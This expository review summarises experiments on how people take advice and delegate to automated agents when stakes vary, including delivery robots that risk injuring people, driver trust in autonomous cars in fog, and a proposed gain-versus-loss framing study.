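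The adviser's ability mattered much more. In the first experiment, people saw figures for their own accuracy and the adviser's beforehand. They moved 0.35 of the way toward an adviser about as accurate as themselves, and 0.49 of the way toward one that was 20 percentage points more accurate.

People took high stakes more seriously. In the first experiment, they spent 4.3 seconds on the final answer when the stakes were high and 3.6 when they were low, but about half their final answers were accurate either way. They learned the stakes only after giving their first answer, so the stakes could not have affected how hard they tried on it.

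The real stakes were smaller than they looked. Introzzi paid participants the average of their high-stakes results plus the average of their low-stakes results. In the second experiment, each person made 78 high-stakes decisions, so the €30 difference between a right and a wrong answer changed their pay by only about 38 cents. Introzzi also capped total pay at €25. The experiments are good evidence that large numbers on a screen don't change how people weigh advice, but weaker evidence about decisions in which people could lose a lot. Introzzi also cites a 2024 paper by Løhre and Halkjelsvik that links high stakes to giving more weight to other people's advice.

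### When other people could be hurt

People may be less willing to hand over a task if a failure could injure someone. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to choose between manual and automated delivery for 108 packages. Manual delivery always succeeded, while the automated vehicle succeeded 60, 80 or 100 percent of the time, and participants could see its record. Manual delivery paid 10 percent more or 10 percent less than the vehicle would earn on average, so someone concerned only with average profit would have delegated about half the deliveries.

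| What a failure could damage | Deliveries delegated to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

Participants delegated much less when there was a risk of injury, and said in interviews that no amount of money could justify hurting someone. But they delegated more when property was at risk than when only the vehicle was, so a more harmful failure did not always make people more cautious. Some participants said they considered property damage negligible, which could explain why they ignored it but not why they delegated more.

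The risk of injury reduced delegation mainly when the vehicle had failed before. When it had never failed, participants delegated 83 percent of deliveries even with people in the way. This is consistent with participants responding to a real chance of harm and not just to the sight of people nearby.

The experiment's rules made manual delivery perfectly safe, so any injury was a loss that participants could avoid by not delegating. In real traffic, human drivers also hit people. If a human driver injured someone on 2 percent of deliveries and the vehicle on 1 percent, the same concern for others would favor the vehicle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people trust machines less whenever lives are at stake.

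Liehner and colleagues varied the kind of harm and left later studies to test prospect theory by varying gains and losses. Their participants were unpaid volunteers, and both the profits and the injuries were imaginary. The setting had a small effect, although the payoffs followed the same rules in both settings. People delegated 52 percent of deliveries in a hospital, where a robot carried a liver to an operating room, and 56 percent in a warehouse.

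### A greater chance of harm

Danger can also increase when harm becomes more likely but no more severe. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with 36 drivers in a simulator. The car steered and kept its speed by itself, but drivers had to take over to get around stopped vehicles. While driving, they earned a point for each letter they found on a touchscreen and lost 25 points for each collision or emergency stop.

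Each person drove in clear weather and in fog, with warnings that were always right and with warnings that were false alarms 30 percent of the time. Fog cut the time between seeing a stopped vehicle and reaching it from 14 seconds to 7. The penalty for a crash stayed the same, so fog didn't change the size of the stakes or their framing.

Petersen and colleagues expected fog to raise trust and reliance by making drivers feel more vulnerable. In preliminary ratings from 27 drivers, fog had little effect on trust, while false alarms lowered it. The researchers had not yet analyzed the drivers' behavior. Fog also made the warnings more useful because drivers could see less. Needing the system more might have offset drivers' greater fear that it would fail, leaving trust about the same.

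*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice. One of them, a 2024 experiment by Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, compared trust in AI and human advisers at different levels of risk. When the risk was high, people trusted the AI less relative to the human. Risk affected stated trust more than reliance.

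A fall in relative trust could also mean that people came to trust the human more, rather than the AI less. In the convoy experiments, one group of researchers found that people followed a human adviser less when the risk was higher, so people in danger don't always prefer a human. Fike and colleagues point out that most of the experiments they reviewed only described a risk, so participants had nothing real to lose.

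### Changing only the framing

None of these experiments changed only whether people saw the same stakes as gains or losses. A researcher could do this by adapting the drone simulation so that each enemy is worth up to 80 points. One group would start with nothing and gain 60 points by intervening, or 80 if they left the enemy to the teammate and it succeeded. The other group would start with 80 points for each enemy and lose 20 by intervening, or all 80 if they left the enemy to the teammate and it failed.

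Both groups would end up with 60 points if they intervened, and with 80 or nothing if they didn't, so intervening gave the higher expected score only if the teammate's chance of success was below 75 percent. By the value formula, however, people who saw gains would intervene if that chance was below about 78 percent, and people who saw losses only if it was below about 70 percent. With a teammate that succeeded 75 percent of the time, people who saw gains should therefore intervene more than people who saw losses.

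The theory predicts an effect of framing only within a narrow range, so an experiment with a 95 percent reliable teammate would probably find no effect even if the theory is right. To test the size of the stakes separately, the researcher could make each point worth one cent for half of each group and ten cents for the other half.
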